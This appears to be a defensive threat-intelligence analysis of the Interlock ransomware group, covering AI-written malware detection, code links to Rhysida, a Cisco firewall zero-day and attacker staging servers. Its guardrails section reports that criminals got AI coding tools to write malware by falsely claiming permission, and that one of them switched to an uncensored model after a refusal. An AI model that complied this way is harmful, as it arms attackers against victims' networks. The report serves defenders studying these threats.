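Identifying which model wrote a piece of code is even harder. When Orel and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify the model family, such as OpenAI's or Google's Gemini, the average score was 0.15 for models in the training data and 0.05 for new models from the same families. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a much better result by Bisztray and colleagues, who told five LLMs apart with 95.4% accuracy. But all the code in that test came from those five known models, and an investigator has no such shortlist. IBM could not determine which model produced Slopoly.

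Editing can also make a detector fail. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a detector in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* that was 99.2% accurate on Python and 96.7% on Java. They then made small changes that did not affect what the code did, such as renaming a variable or replacing one type of loop with another. Accuracy fell to 26.0% on Python and 32.5% on Java. An algorithm had chosen the changes to fool the detector, so casual editing would probably reduce accuracy less. Training the detector on edited examples restored its accuracy to 96.9% and 94.4%.

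The effect of an edit depends on the detector. *CodeVision* (2025) describes one that performed well on code with renamed variables but did worse when the researchers mixed in human-written code or translated the program into another language.

A person and an LLM may well have both contributed to Slopoly. A person could have written the backdoor and asked an LLM to tidy it, or an LLM could have written a draft for a person to adapt. In tests by Orel and colleagues, the best detector labelled 58% of mixed code as entirely machine-written and only 39% as mixed. IBM's clues are similarly better evidence that an LLM was involved than of how much it wrote.

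Investigators also lack the original prompt. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) compared how predictable human and LLM code are to a language model. The scores overlapped heavily when the model had only the code, and were easier to separate when it also had a description of the task.

Slopoly is a script, so IBM could read its comments. Most compiled programs, such as the Windows version of the Interlock ransomware, lose their comments when the developer converts them into machine instructions. Kaye and IBM both consider this a serious obstacle to spotting AI-written malware. The lack of comments in Hive0163's compiled tools is therefore not evidence that people wrote them.

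### Whether the group got around guardrails

Guardrails are training and filters that developers add to make a model refuse harmful requests. IBM argues that Slopoly's variable names show the model meant to write something malicious, so its guardrails, "if present", must have failed. IBM's text does not list the names, but the heartbeat message it reproduces labels the infected computer a "bot", a common term for a machine under an intruder's control.

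The argument holds only if the model chose the names. If a person or the builder added them later, they are not evidence of what the original request was. The qualification "if present" also matters because criminals can use models without effective guardrails, in which case the group would have had nothing to get around.

Even a model with working guardrails might write a backdoor for someone who appeared to have a legitimate use for it, because testers who break into clients' networks with permission also use backdoors and C2 servers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a Cisco Talos study of logs of criminals' requests to AI tools. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks. One criminal whose model refused a request switched to an uncensored model, which fulfilled it.

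IBM's conclusion is plausible if the group used a mainstream model, but it shows little about the group's skill, because a single false sentence may have been enough.

### Whether the model was a weak one

IBM calls the script "mediocre at best" and infers that a less advanced model produced it. This inference is weaker than the inference that an LLM wrote the script, because the quality of the code also depends on the user. Biasini and his colleagues found that novices got limited tools out of AI and struggled to improve them, while skilled users got sophisticated ones. A leading model could have produced a mediocre backdoor in response to a vague request, or to a precise request for a simple one, since a script that only has to relay commands doesn't need to be elaborate.

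Ramos-Beauchamp told IT Brew that the mediocrity was "likely temporary". She expected scripts to get better both because models would improve and because attackers would learn to prompt them.

According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, which their developers run as a service. This makes it more plausible that Hive0163 had access to a strong model. But the logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the study would tend to miss criminals who ran a model on their own hardware without such tools. The study also dates from August 2026, months after the attack.

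A weak model may still have written the script. IBM expects most criminals to use free, anonymous services or models they host themselves, which may be less capable than the best paid ones. But the script's quality alone is not enough to show whether it came from a weak model, a careless or undemanding user of a stronger one, or a mediocre human programmer.

### Whether the attack was a live trial

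Like the script's late arrival, its code somewhat supports IBM's view that Hive0163 was testing Slopoly in a real attack. The detailed log would help a developer find faults, and the unused Jitter function suggests that the tool was unfinished or that nobody had checked it closely.

Other details suggest the tool was ready for regular use. A builder is most useful to someone who plans to make many copies. Slopoly's server had a login page for operators, and the scheduled task had a name that would look normal on a Windows machine. The group also left the script in place for more than a week, longer than a quick test would require.

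These details are compatible with a trial of a nearly finished product. The commands that IBM could not recover might have shown whether Hive0163 was testing Slopoly with harmless commands or using it in the ordinary way, to search for or copy files.

If Slopoly turned up repeatedly in later attacks, the group had presumably decided that it worked. Its absence would be harder to interpret, because IBM expects criminals to use AI to make malware that they discard after one attack. The group might have been satisfied with Slopoly and still have generated something new the next time.

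### What would confirm that an LLM wrote it

The best evidence would be a log of the conversation that produced the script. Biasini and his colleagues note that AI coding tools leave such logs on the user's computer, and criminals sometimes expose them by mistake. A log from before the attack, with a request for a backdoor and a reply that closely matched Slopoly, would leave little doubt that a model wrote it. The log would also identify the model and show the user's prompts, which would largely settle the questions about guardrails and model quality.

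If the group used a commercial service, the company behind it might find the same conversation in its records, provided it kept them and knew what to search for. A model run on the group's own computers would leave no copy with an outside company.

Earlier drafts of Slopoly or its builder would be useful but less conclusive. If large, polished blocks of code appeared in them all at once, an LLM might have written the code, or the developer might have copied it from elsewhere. Investigators could also ask several models to write a similar backdoor and compare the results with Slopoly, but a resemblance would prove little because models learn to program largely from code that people wrote.

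The strongest evidence against IBM's conclusion would be an older public script with the same structure and comments, especially one from before LLMs could write working programs. It would mean that Hive0163 had probably copied most or all of Slopoly from a person.

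## What code comparison shows about the group's tools and its ties to Rhysida

Analysts compare malicious programs to find out which ones have the same origin. IBM X-Force compared more than a dozen malware variants from activity around Interlock and Rhysida and found that several of the backdoors probably derive from the same code. This is some of the best evidence that the two operations are connected, but it is weaker evidence of how they are connected, because criminals also sell, share and copy code.

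### How analysts recognise related programs

All backdoors share some features because they must receive commands and carry them out. Analysts give more weight to details that a second programmer would be unlikely to choose independently, such as the layout of a message, the number assigned to each command, or a constant (a fixed value written into the code). Leftover code that no longer does anything is especially useful, because nobody has a reason to write it from scratch.

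If two backdoors contact the same C2 server in the same month, the same people were probably using both, whoever wrote them. Shared code is evidence about the authors, who may never have taken part in an attack.

In *ITG23 crypters highlight cooperation between cyber criminal groups*, Hammond, Villadsen and Mühr (2022) compared the MountLocker ransomware with IcedID, malware that began as a tool for online bank fraud. Both kept debugging logs in almost the same format and had nearly identical decryption routines. Attackers had also used the two together several times, so the researchers suggested that the IcedID group ran MountLocker. Leaked chats gave this some support. When a boss asked which ransomware his staff had been disguising, the answer included files from "Leo", who was probably part of the IcedID group.

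Code comparison can also mislead. The source code of Gozi, another banking program, has leaked, and no single group now develops or operates it. Two attacks that use closely related versions of Gozi may have nothing else in common.

### Why a private crypter points to a relationship

A group's use of a private crypter suggests that it is in contact with the developer, because the developer often disguises the malware personally, so the group has to send the file and get it back.

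Leaked chats from ITG23, the TrickBot and Conti group, show this arrangement from the inside. A Ukrainian researcher published them in February 2022. A manager called Bentley ran a team that wrote crypters and used them to disguise malware for the group and its partners. In an August 2021 status report, he listed 13 disguised files for "Project Leo", which Hammond and colleagues think was IcedID.

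The chats also confirm a relationship that IBM's analysts would have inferred from a shared crypter alone. In December 2021, a contact asked Bentley about disguising Qakbot, another gang's malware, and he agreed to try. The analysts first found an ITG23 crypter on Qakbot in late February 2022.

A crypter becomes weaker evidence of who is behind a file as more people get access to it. IBM X-Force's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* tracked ITG23's crypters after the group closed Conti in May 2022 and split up. Eight of the thirteen crypters disappeared, but several of the new factions kept using the other five. One of the five, Dave, was found on fifteen different programs within about a year, including two kinds of ransomware. By then, finding Dave on a file suggested contact with someone in a network of former colleagues, but not with a particular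 gang.

Some crypters are available to anyone who pays. Qakbot's operators had used one of these, CryptOne. If two gangs use the same public crypter, that shows only that they share a supplier.

### The tools and what they do

IBM X-Force separates the main tools as follows.

| Tool | Function | First seen | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| JunkFiction crypter | Disguises other malware | May 2024 | |
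| Supper | Full remote control | July 2024 | SocksShell, WINDYTWIST |
| JunkFiction downloader | First foothold | September 2024 | Dormouse |
| NodeSnake | First foothold | January 2025 | CORNFLAKE |
| InterlockRAT | Full remote control | After Supper | Some companies use this name for NodeSnake too |

The security company Quorum Cyber named NodeSnake and analysed two samples from attacks on British higher-education organisations in January and March 2025. The second was considerably more advanced. Seals (2025) reports in *Quorum Cyber Discovers Two Variants of Remote Access Trojan Malware NodeSnake* that the company thought the malware highly likely to belong to Interlock because of the servers involved. The latest version IBM has seen supports nine commands, the newest of which takes a screenshot.

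Supper does much the same job as InterlockRAT, and both exist in C/C++, JavaScript and Java. Later versions of Supper can receive and save new C2 addresses, which helps the attackers keep access if they lose a server.

Forescout describes "Interlock RAT" as a family with at least four variants, including NodeSnake. An article about Interlock RAT may therefore be about the malware IBM calls NodeSnake.

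The JunkFiction crypter is named for the large amount of useless code in its loader. This code separates the malicious parts, making them harder for security software to recognise, and can waste an analyst's time. IBM has found the crypter on the Interlock ransomware, Supper and several password-stealing programs, among others.

The JunkFiction downloader poses as an installer for a program such as Chrome, Edge or Microsoft Teams. It fetches the genuine installer as well as malware, so the user gets the expected program. IBM tied the fake Teams installers of December 2025 to Hive0163 with high confidence because, during an Interlock attack, the attackers went to the download site themselves and installed the program from there.

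The JunkFiction crypter and Supper are both older than the Interlock ransomware, which appeared in September 2024. The earliest Supper samples were packed with JunkFiction, so the developers of the two tools were probably either in contact or the same people before Interlock appeared.

### How strong the overlaps are

The same people were very probably using both NodeSnake and the JunkFiction downloader. From November 2024 to February 2025, IBM X-Force tracked campaigns that bundled malware in the same kind of package. In November the package contained JunkFiction, and a few months later it contained NodeSnake. Some samples of the two programs contacted the same server, and both requested the same unusual web address path during the same period. The programs also follow similar logic, which suggests a common developer, but this evidence is weaker because a programmer can imitate another program's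 design.

The JavaScript versions of NodeSnake and InterlockRAT are very similar, both have contacted the same C2 servers, and attackers often install one straight after the other. IBM thinks both are parts of one framework.

There is also strong evidence that InterlockRAT and Supper share an origin. Their messages describing the infected computer are similar, and their Java versions use the same structure to record which edition of the backdoor is running. Both shut down if the server's first reply contains the code 2, and delete themselves if it contains the code 1.

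Each command in Supper has its own number and an extra value that the program rarely uses. For four commands (relaying traffic, disconnecting, shutting down and self-deletion), the extra value is the number of the same command in InterlockRAT. This match is the most telling detail, because someone copying InterlockRAT's behavior would not need the extra values. They look like remains of a numbering system that both programs inherited.

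Supper and InterlockRAT encrypt their traffic differently, and Supper begins its first message with a marker that InterlockRAT lacks. IBM treats them as separate implementations, so the evidence better supports a common ancestor or team of developers than one program under two names.

The self-deletion component is moderate evidence that the developers drew on the same collection of parts. Older versions of Supper contained a tiny program file that only deleted Supper from the disk. The Interlock ransomware contains the same file, and IBM X-Force also found it in the JunkFiction downloader. Any competent programmer could write a replacement in minutes, so its presence in all three suggests a shared source. But anyone with a sample of Supper could have extracted the file and reused it. The match matters mainly because it connects Supper to the ransomware itself, whereas the other code overlaps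 involve only backdoors and downloaders.

#### NodeSnake and ModeloRAT

ModeloRAT is a Python backdoor that Huntress' *Dissecting CrashFix* described in January 2026. Its operators, whom Huntress calls KongTuke, installed it only on computers that belonged to an organisation's Windows network. On home computers, the infection ended with the message "TEST PAYLOAD!!!!".

IBM X-Force noticed that ModeloRAT and NodeSnake encrypt their traffic with the same cipher and then check for the same four-byte marker. If the check fails, NodeSnake reports "Invalid version decrypt" and ModeloRAT reports "Invalid version key". ModeloRAT also appears to extend the list of system details that NodeSnake collects, and the two accept similar commands.

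The commands are weak evidence, because most backdoors of this type need them. The four-byte marker is much stronger evidence. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two programmers choosing at random would almost never pick the same one. Programmers usually choose values that mean something to them, which makes a coincidence more likely, but it is still hard to believe here.

Copying is more plausible. NodeSnake is a script, so anyone with a sample can study its code, and an LLM could do much of the translation from JavaScript to Python. KongTuke had delivered NodeSnake in 2025, so it could easily have obtained a copy. The overlap is therefore strong evidence that one program borrowed from the other, or both from a third, but weak evidence that the same people wrote them.

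IBM adds that the attackers in a ModeloRAT case that Rapid7 published in May 2026 used an exploit very similar to one on a server that Hive0163 probably ran. This makes a working relationship more likely, though exploits circulate among criminals too.

### Interlock and Vanilla Tempest

Because Rhysida is a ransomware-as-a-service, "Rhysida's tools" could mean the tools of several different groups. IBM's comparison concerns one of them, Vanilla Tempest.

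| Function | Interlock | Vanilla Tempest |
|---|---|---|
| Downloader | NodeSnake, JunkFiction downloader | Endico |
| Crypter | JunkFiction | Tomb |
| Backdoor | InterlockRAT, Supper | Broomstick, Supper |
| Ransomware | Interlock | Rhysida, INC and possibly others |

The two groups work in similar stages. In a Rhysida-type infection from late 2025, a fake Teams installer containing Endico downloaded Broomstick, a backdoor that other companies call Oyster or CleanUpLoader. The operators added a password stealer about three minutes later and Supper a few minutes after that. Tomb disguised each of these programs.

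Supper is the only malware family in both columns. Interlock's copies are usually wrapped in the JunkFiction crypter, and Vanilla Tempest's in Tomb. A single team behind both sets of attacks would have little reason to pay for or maintain two crypters for one backdoor. The difference suggests two groups, each with its own crypting provider. They may have got Supper from a common source, or one may have got it from the other.

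Forescout questions whether Interlock uses Supper, saying there is no direct evidence that it does. The disagreement seems to be over which samples are Supper. Fortinet and Beazley Security had described malware from Interlock attacks without calling it Supper, and IBM identified it as Supper. SOC Prime's summary of Google research also links a version of NodeSnake to the delivery of WINDYTWIST, which IBM considers to be Supper. IBM's case is stronger because it rests on several intrusions, but most of it depends on IBM's own identification of the malware.

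Researchers also disagree about the fake Chrome update in the 2024 attack that Cisco Talos investigated. Vögele (2025), in *Unmasking TAG-124*, identifies the program as CleanUpLoader and says this strengthens the suspected connection between Interlock and Rhysida. IBM X-Force treats it as the JunkFiction downloader. IBM's view looks better supported, because the download site and the behaviour Cisco Talos described, including the genuine Chrome installer and the restart at login, match IBM's description of JunkFiction. If IBM is right, the attack is not evidence that Interlock used one of Rhysida's backdoors.

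### TAG-124, a supplier to both

The traffic distribution system that the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future calls TAG-124 overlaps with what Huntress calls KongTuke. TAG-124's operators hack WordPress websites, including the site of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS, and add a script that checks each visitor's location, browser and operating system.

Rhysida attackers used TAG-124 in May 2024, and it has appeared in Interlock-related infections since September 2024. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection between Rhysida and Interlock. Vögele, of Recorded Future, lists at least four other users, including a group that combines financial crime with espionage.

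Vögele also presents two signs that TAG-124 has a closer relationship with Interlock than with an ordinary customer. One involves a US defence manufacturer. Between 24 February and 1 March 2025, an address belonging to the company was contacting one of Interlock's C2 servers. By 5 March, TAG-124 had hacked the company's website, and later that month the company appeared on Interlock's leak site. Vögele thinks some form of collaboration is more likely than coincidence. But TAG-124's operators hack many websites, mostly opportunistically, so a few will belong to ransomware victims by chance. The first known sign of Interlock's malware also predates that of the website hack, so there is no evidence that Interlock got in through the website.

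The other sign is a server that communicated with TAG-124's internal systems until 23 March 2025 and began communicating with Interlock's shortly afterwards. Vögele considers it somewhat unlikely that an unrelated group would take over the server so quickly, but calls the idea of a closer relationship speculative. TAG-124 rents most of its delivery servers from a hosting company that Interlock also uses regularly, so Interlock could have received the server by coincidence after TAG-124 gave it up.

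ModeloRAT may be a third sign. ReliaQuest's *Help Desk Lures Drop KongTuke's Evolved ModeloRAT* describes the backdoor as a hallmark of KongTuke, so its resemblance to NodeSnake suggests that code, as well as victims, passed between the supplier and the ransomware group. Google Cloud Security's *A Cereal Offender* describes a more conventional arrangement, in which a group Google calls UNC5518 runs fake verification pages as a service and a separate group, UNC5774, uses the access to install NodeSnake. Google's account and the code overlaps IBM found can both be correct, since suppliers and customers who work together for long enough may start sharing tools.

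### The links to TrickBot and Conti

The evidence of a connection to former TrickBot and Conti developers comes mainly from Dave, a crypter that criminals kept using after ITG23 broke up. IBM X-Force reports that they now use it less often, on Broomstick, Supper and the IceNova backdoor. IBM attributes IceNova to the IcedID group, ITG23's old partner, and has consistently found it encrypted with Dave since the first samples in August 2023. In late 2025, Poland's national cybersecurity team, CERT Polska, reported an incident in which Dave disguised both IceNova and Supper.

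Code-signing certificates add some support. A certificate is a digital identity document that makes a program look trustworthy to Windows and to browsers. Criminals used one certificate to sign Broomstick and IceNova, and another to sign two copies of Supper, one inside Tomb and one inside Dave. The certificates are weaker evidence than the crypter because criminals buy them, so two gangs could share a certificate because they used the same seller. In May 2026, Microsoft disrupted a business that signed malware for paying customers, and Microsoft's report mentioned Rhysida infections.

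Both kinds of evidence concern Rhysida more than Interlock. None of the Dave samples in IBM's study comes from a known Interlock attack, and Interlock has its own preferred crypter. In March, IBM X-Force wrote of "suspected relationships" between Hive0163 and people who used to develop crypters for ITG23. The June study explains how such people may be connected to Supper's users in general, but it provides little evidence connecting them directly to Hive0163. This evidence does not justify describing Interlock as a successor to Conti.

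### Offshoot, shared developers or bought code

Cisco Talos suggested in November 2024, with low confidence, that Interlock had emerged from Rhysida's operators or developers. Much of its evidence was that both groups sent stolen data to Azure with AzCopy, gave their ransomware the same false file name, and wrote ransom notes in the tone of a helpful adviser who has found a security problem. These shared habits are some evidence of a link, but the groups could have learned them from each other's victims, published reports, or attackers who had worked with both.

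Talos also found that the two ransomware programs have similar lists of folders and file types to skip. Forescout calls the lists nearly identical, with the entries in the same order. But the first eight of the fourteen folders on Interlock's list are in alphabetical order, as a computer would display them, so two programmers could easily produce that part independently. A match among the other six, which follow no obvious order, would be more persuasive.

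Talos's low confidence was appropriate, because even an exact match would not show that the same people wrote both programs. Talos had published Rhysida's list in August 2023, more than a year before Interlock appeared, so Interlock's developers could have copied it.

Forescout offers three explanations for the lists: Interlock is Rhysida under a new name, former Rhysida operators founded it, or new people acquired Rhysida's tools. A change of name is the least likely, because Rhysida did not shut down when Interlock appeared, and it claimed about as many victims as Interlock in 2025.

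An offshoot is harder to rule out, because a few people could have left Rhysida in 2024 with knowledge of its methods while the rest carried on. However, the two main bodies of evidence point to different parts of Rhysida. The lists point to the ransomware's developers, while Supper points to Vanilla Tempest, a group that rents the ransomware and that installed Supper before an attack with a different ransomware, INC, in September 2024. People who left either group would not necessarily have had both Supper and Rhysida's source code.

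Shared developers would explain the backdoors well. One person or team may have written the code behind Supper and InterlockRAT, kept InterlockRAT for Interlock, and supplied Supper to a few other attackers. This explanation fits the leftover command numbers, the self-deletion file found in both Supper and the ransomware, and the JunkFiction disguise on the earliest copies of Supper. It also doesn't require anyone from Rhysida to have joined Interlock.

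Interlock's developers might instead have bought Supper's source code in 2024 and turned it into InterlockRAT, which could leave similar traces. Such deals have a precedent, since former ITG23 members acquired malware from developers connected to FIN7, another criminal group. After a single purchase, the programs would become less alike over time, whereas shared developers would tend to make the same improvements to both. The common structure in the Java versions may be an example of continued sharing, but IBM does not say when Supper's developers added its Java version.

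On the evidence, shared developers seem somewhat more likely than a one-off purchase, and both seem more likely than a simple offshoot. IBM X-Force concludes only that its research indicates "a relationship or lineage" between the two sets of criminals, and says the exact nature of that relationship remains unknown.

### How exclusive the tools are

IBM acknowledges that its map of relationships assumes the malware is "not broadly commoditized". If anyone could buy Supper on a criminal forum, its appearance in both Interlock and Rhysida attacks would be almost no evidence that the two are connected. Based on years of tracking samples, IBM has medium to high confidence that each tool has comparatively few users.

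A widely sold backdoor should turn up inside many different crypters and in attacks by many unrelated groups. Supper fits this pattern only in part. IBM has found it inside three crypters, and attackers have installed it after infections with at least five other kinds of malware, including Gootloader, which belongs to a separate access broker. This is consistent with a product sold to a few customers. Besides Interlock and Vanilla Tempest, it may also have others, because the IceNova cases may involve someone else, so Supper alone is weak evidence of a link.

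InterlockRAT looks much more exclusive, as IBM has seen it only in Interlock incidents, but this evidence may be circular. If investigators find InterlockRAT in an attack that defenders stopped early, they will probably label the attack "Interlock" because of the backdoor, and the label will then count as further evidence that only Interlock uses it. Cases avoid this problem if the ransomware also appeared, as in the early-2026 intrusion, or if investigators based the attribution on servers, as Quorum Cyber did for NodeSnake.

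### One team or several subgroups

In March, IBM X-Force described Hive0163 as a set of shifting subclusters and said its members had probably written at least some of the group's tools. ITG23 is an example of this kind of organisation. Hammond and colleagues describe it as a "group of groups" with common managers and shared departments, one of which made the crypters.

Some evidence favours a more centralised organisation. Vögele traced C2 servers for one of Interlock's backdoors to a single administrative panel. Activity on the panel matched working hours in time zones that include Russia and neighbouring countries, stopped or fell at lunchtime, and increased at weekends, when fewer of a victim's staff are working. Forescout found that the attackers used the same distinctive password against virtual machine servers in different intrusions, which unconnected teams would be unlikely to do.

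Forescout nevertheless says that Interlock has operated as a ransomware-as-a-service since February 2025, contrary to IBM, Sophos and Arctic Wolf. It points out that some recent attackers copied data at full speed without trying to be selective, and suggests that they were either less skilled affiliates or in a hurry to avoid detection, though attackers in a hurry need not be affiliates. Vögele found no advertisements or other signs of recruitment.

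Hive0163's mix of tools could reflect subgroups. In the March 2025 attack that Fortinet investigated, NodeSnake led to Supper, while in IBM's case from early 2026 it led to InterlockRAT. Two subgroups might have preferred different backdoors, or one team might have replaced an older backdoor with a newer one. To tell which, analysts would need enough intrusions from the same period to see whether particular backdoors, servers and habits regularly appear together.

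## What exposed servers and honeypots revealed

Investigators usually learn about a ransomware group from what it leaves on victims' machines. Amazon and IBM also examined staging servers, where attackers keep tools before sending them to victims. Amazon found one in March 2026 after its analysts posed as a victim, and IBM later described two that Hive0163 probably ran. Such servers can hold tools the group has not used yet, but their contents alone seldom show which tools it used or against whom.

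### How Amazon found the attacks

A honeypot is a computer that defenders connect to the internet as bait. It has no ordinary users, so most of its traffic comes from people or programs looking for something to attack. Amazon runs a worldwide network of honeypots called MadPot, and Amazon's analysts can search past traffic for attacks that nobody recognised at the time.

This is especially useful for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. The flaw in this case, CVE-2026-20131, was in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center. Administrators use this product to manage their organisation's Cisco firewalls from one place, according to The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure*.

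The web page for administering Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center does not adequately check objects it receives as a stream of bytes before unpacking them. An attacker can send an object that runs their own code during unpacking. According to GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, the attacker needs no password and gains root access, meaning full control of the system. The risk is lower if the page is not reachable from the public internet. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center* gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

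Unlike the fake updates and ClickFix pages in CISA's July 2025 advisory, this method does not depend on tricking a user.

Cisco disclosed the flaw and released a fix on 4 March 2026. One of its employees had found it during internal security testing, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco FMC flaw was exploited by Interlock weeks before patch (CVE-2026-20131)*. Amazon's analysts then searched the MadPot data for earlier attacks and found some from 26 January. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* puts the gap between those attacks and the disclosure at 36 days, though it is 37 by the calendar. It also refers to "a week's head start", which is probably a mistake, because the attackers had more than five weeks.

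Each attack included two web addresses. One supplied settings for the exploit. Vulnerable systems would upload a particular file to the other, so the attackers could check whether the exploit had worked. Amazon's analysts uploaded the expected file themselves, and the attackers responded with instructions to download and run a Linux program from another server. When the analysts fetched the program, they found that the attackers had left their whole toolkit exposed on the poorly secured server.

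Amazon published its findings on 18 March. Cisco confirmed the same day that attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026). By then, customers had had a fix for two weeks without knowing how urgent it was. Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) reports that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub had posted an allegedly working exploit on 11 March. On 19 March, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal civilian agencies until 22 March to deal with it.

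Even an organisation that installed the fix on 4 March may already have had intruders, and the patch would not remove a backdoor they had installed in February. AWS therefore advises Cisco's customers to look for signs of compromise as well as to patch.

The evidence that Interlock was behind the January attacks is weaker than for the March attacks. The exposed server was active in March, and AWS describes the January activity only as "potentially related" to the flaw. AWS's list of technical traces shows that some traffic in both periods had the same browser label and set up encrypted connections in the same distinctive way, which suggests that the attackers used the same software. But two groups that had bought the same exploit could leave the same traces. Amazon attributes the January attacks to Interlock without qualification, and may have evidence it has not published.

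Amazon does not say how many organisations the attackers broke into. Honeypots cannot provide that number, because they record only the attacks aimed at them.

### The tools on the exposed server

The attackers had sorted the server's contents into folders for individual targets. They used each folder to send tools to the target's machines and to receive files from them.

One tool was a script for surveying a Windows network. It records each computer's hardware, software, running services, network connections and Remote Desktop logins. It lists the user's files and collects browsing history and saved passwords from five browsers. It also inventories virtual machines, which fits CISA's observation that the group concentrates on encrypting them. The script makes a folder for each computer in one shared location and compresses the results. AWS infers that the attackers meant to run it on many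 machines before encrypting the whole organisation. The shared location was on a named computer, so the attackers had probably adapted this copy to a network they were already inside.

Amazon also found the same backdoor written in both JavaScript and Java. Its functions match IBM's description of InterlockRAT, though Amazon does not use that name. Amazon says the duplication is a precaution, since defenders who find one version may miss the other. Having both may also be convenient, because a given machine may be able to run only one.

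A third backdoor, for web servers, runs only in memory, so antivirus software that scans files would miss it. The attackers could deliver it in place of the Linux program that Amazon's analysts had received. A much simpler tool accepts a connection, sends a greeting and disconnects, probably so the attackers can check that their code is running or that they can reach the machine.

Another script turns a Linux server into a relay, which forwards the attackers' traffic so that it appears to come from the relay. The script also protects the relay against password guessing, presumably to keep other criminals out, and wipes the relay's logs every five minutes. AWS says this makes it "nearly impossible" to trace attacks to their source. That seems too strong, because the company hosting the relay may keep its own traffic records, and investigators who seize or monitor a working relay can see where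 it forwards data.

The attackers also used ScreenConnect, a commercial program that IT departments use to control computers remotely. It gives them another way in if defenders remove the custom backdoors, and its traffic can pass for ordinary IT support. Defenders who find and remove one backdoor may wrongly conclude that the attack is over. AWS recommends checking whether every ScreenConnect installation was authorised.

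Two more of the tools are open-source. Investigators studying an attack use Volatility to examine a computer's memory, which can contain passwords. Amazon found no sign that the attackers had automated its use. Certify looks for mistakes in how an organisation issues the digital certificates that its users and computers log in with. Such a mistake may let an attacker impersonate another user.

AWS also lists a "screen locker" but does not describe it. Recorded Future ran the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious programs, and the sandbox rated it benign. The tool could still be harmful, because a program that only covers the screen might do nothing that an automated test recognises as malicious.

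#### Files altered for each target

Amazon found that the attackers had modified most of the scripts and programs they sent to different targets. The copies did the same job, but each had a different hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Security companies share the hashes of malicious files so that others can block them, but hashes from one victim would have been little use to the next target.

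AWS therefore left most hashes out of its report and recommended looking for behaviour, such as a script that gathers data into folders named after computers. IBM gives similar advice about the group's other malware.

### Why Amazon attributes the tools to Interlock

The best evidence of a link to Interlock is a ransom note among the recovered files. It directs victims to a negotiation site at the same Tor address that Health-ISAC lists for Interlock's leak site. Running a site at that address requires its secret key, so another gang could not set up its own there. A rival that copied the note would be sending its victims to negotiate with Interlock.

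The note also contains an identifier for the victim, which the victim must enter on the negotiation site before a chat opens. Like the note in GuidePoint's case from January 2025, it warns the victim about data protection laws. These features are easier to imitate, but no one has an obvious reason to do so. Together with the backdoors, they make Amazon's attribution of the server convincing.

The attribution applies to the ransomware operation as a whole. If Interlock has a few private partners, one of them could have run this server and used the same note.

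### The time-zone estimate

Amazon's analysts also estimated the operators' time zone. They collected timestamps from the attacks, from files on the server and from data embedded in those files, then tested which time zone made the activity look most like a normal day. The best fit was UTC+3. In that time zone, activity peaked between noon and 18:00 and paused from about 00:30 to 8:30, when the operators were probably asleep. The analysts put their confidence in UTC+3 at 75–80% but don't explain how they arrived at that figure.

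Activity times are better for ruling out distant time zones than for choosing between neighbouring ones. In New York, the same activity would have run from 00:30 to 16:30, an odd schedule for a whole team. At UTC+2, it would have run from 07:30 to 23:30, which is at least as ordinary as the hours at UTC+3.

The Record notes that UTC+3 covers Moscow and several Middle Eastern countries. It also covers Turkey and much of East Africa. Ukraine and Romania use UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer, while Moscow stays on UTC+3 all year. Amazon published before Europe's clocks went forward. Activity records from after the change could help distinguish operators in Moscow from those in Ukraine or Romania, who would probably start an hour earlier by Moscow time.

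The UTC+3 estimate has some independent support from Vögele's earlier study of the group's administrative panel, which used different data and found working hours that fit Russia and neighbouring countries. Together, the two results make a base in or near that region more likely, but they are not strong enough to identify a country. Some criminals work at night or choose hours that suit the attack, and timestamps can be forged. Even if UTC+3 is correct, it does not establish the operators' nationality or whether any government protects them.

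### What IBM found on the staging servers

In its June 2026 study of Interlock and Rhysida, IBM X-Force describes the two servers as "likely operated by Hive0163". It does not set out its reasons in one place, but the servers' contents support the judgement. They held three copies of the Interlock ransomware, each disguised with the JunkFiction crypter, and the backdoors NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and Supper. One server's address is also in the same block of 256 as a C2 server that IBM had linked to the group in March, but this adds only a little because neighbouring addresses often belong to unrelated customers of one hosting company.

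IBM also found AzCopy, ScreenConnect and a port scanner, which shows what services a network's computers offer. The open-source tools included Certify, Volatility and Sliver, which security testers also use to control compromised computers. Other tools steal passwords from Chrome and from Windows settings, or look for databases.

There were also exploits for two Windows flaws. One was PrintNightmare, which became public in 2021, and the other dates from 2023. Exploits this old work only on computers that nobody has updated, but large organisations often have a few such computers.

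IBM considers the range of tools a sign of a "sophisticated and highly capable adversary". The range is weaker evidence of skill than the custom malware, because anyone can download most of the other tools. The variety does suggest that the operators expected to encounter many kinds of networks.

#### A fake update for a named employee

One tool displays a fake Windows update and then asks the user for a password. IBM found that the group built it around CredPhish, an open-source script from the security company Black Hills Infosec. An intruder who controls a computer may still not know its user's password, which could give access to other machines and services. People are used to updates interrupting them, so some will type the password without much thought.

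The copy on the server was set up to show a particular employee's username and company domain, so the attackers had chosen a person to deceive. They may already have been inside the company's network, or they might have worked out the username from the company's public website, where the employee appeared.

IBM did not find the company on Interlock's leak site. The company may have paid, its defenders may have stopped the attack, or the attackers may never have used the tool. The file is evidence of preparation, but it is not enough to count the company as a victim.

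#### A policy that blocks security software

IBM also found a policy file for Windows Defender Application Control, a Microsoft feature that lets an organisation decide which programs its computers may run. Administrators normally use it to block malware. The group's policy instead allowed the programs that run the group's backdoors, as well as PowerShell, two browsers, Dropbox and Google Drive, and blocked parts of Microsoft's and Sophos's security software.

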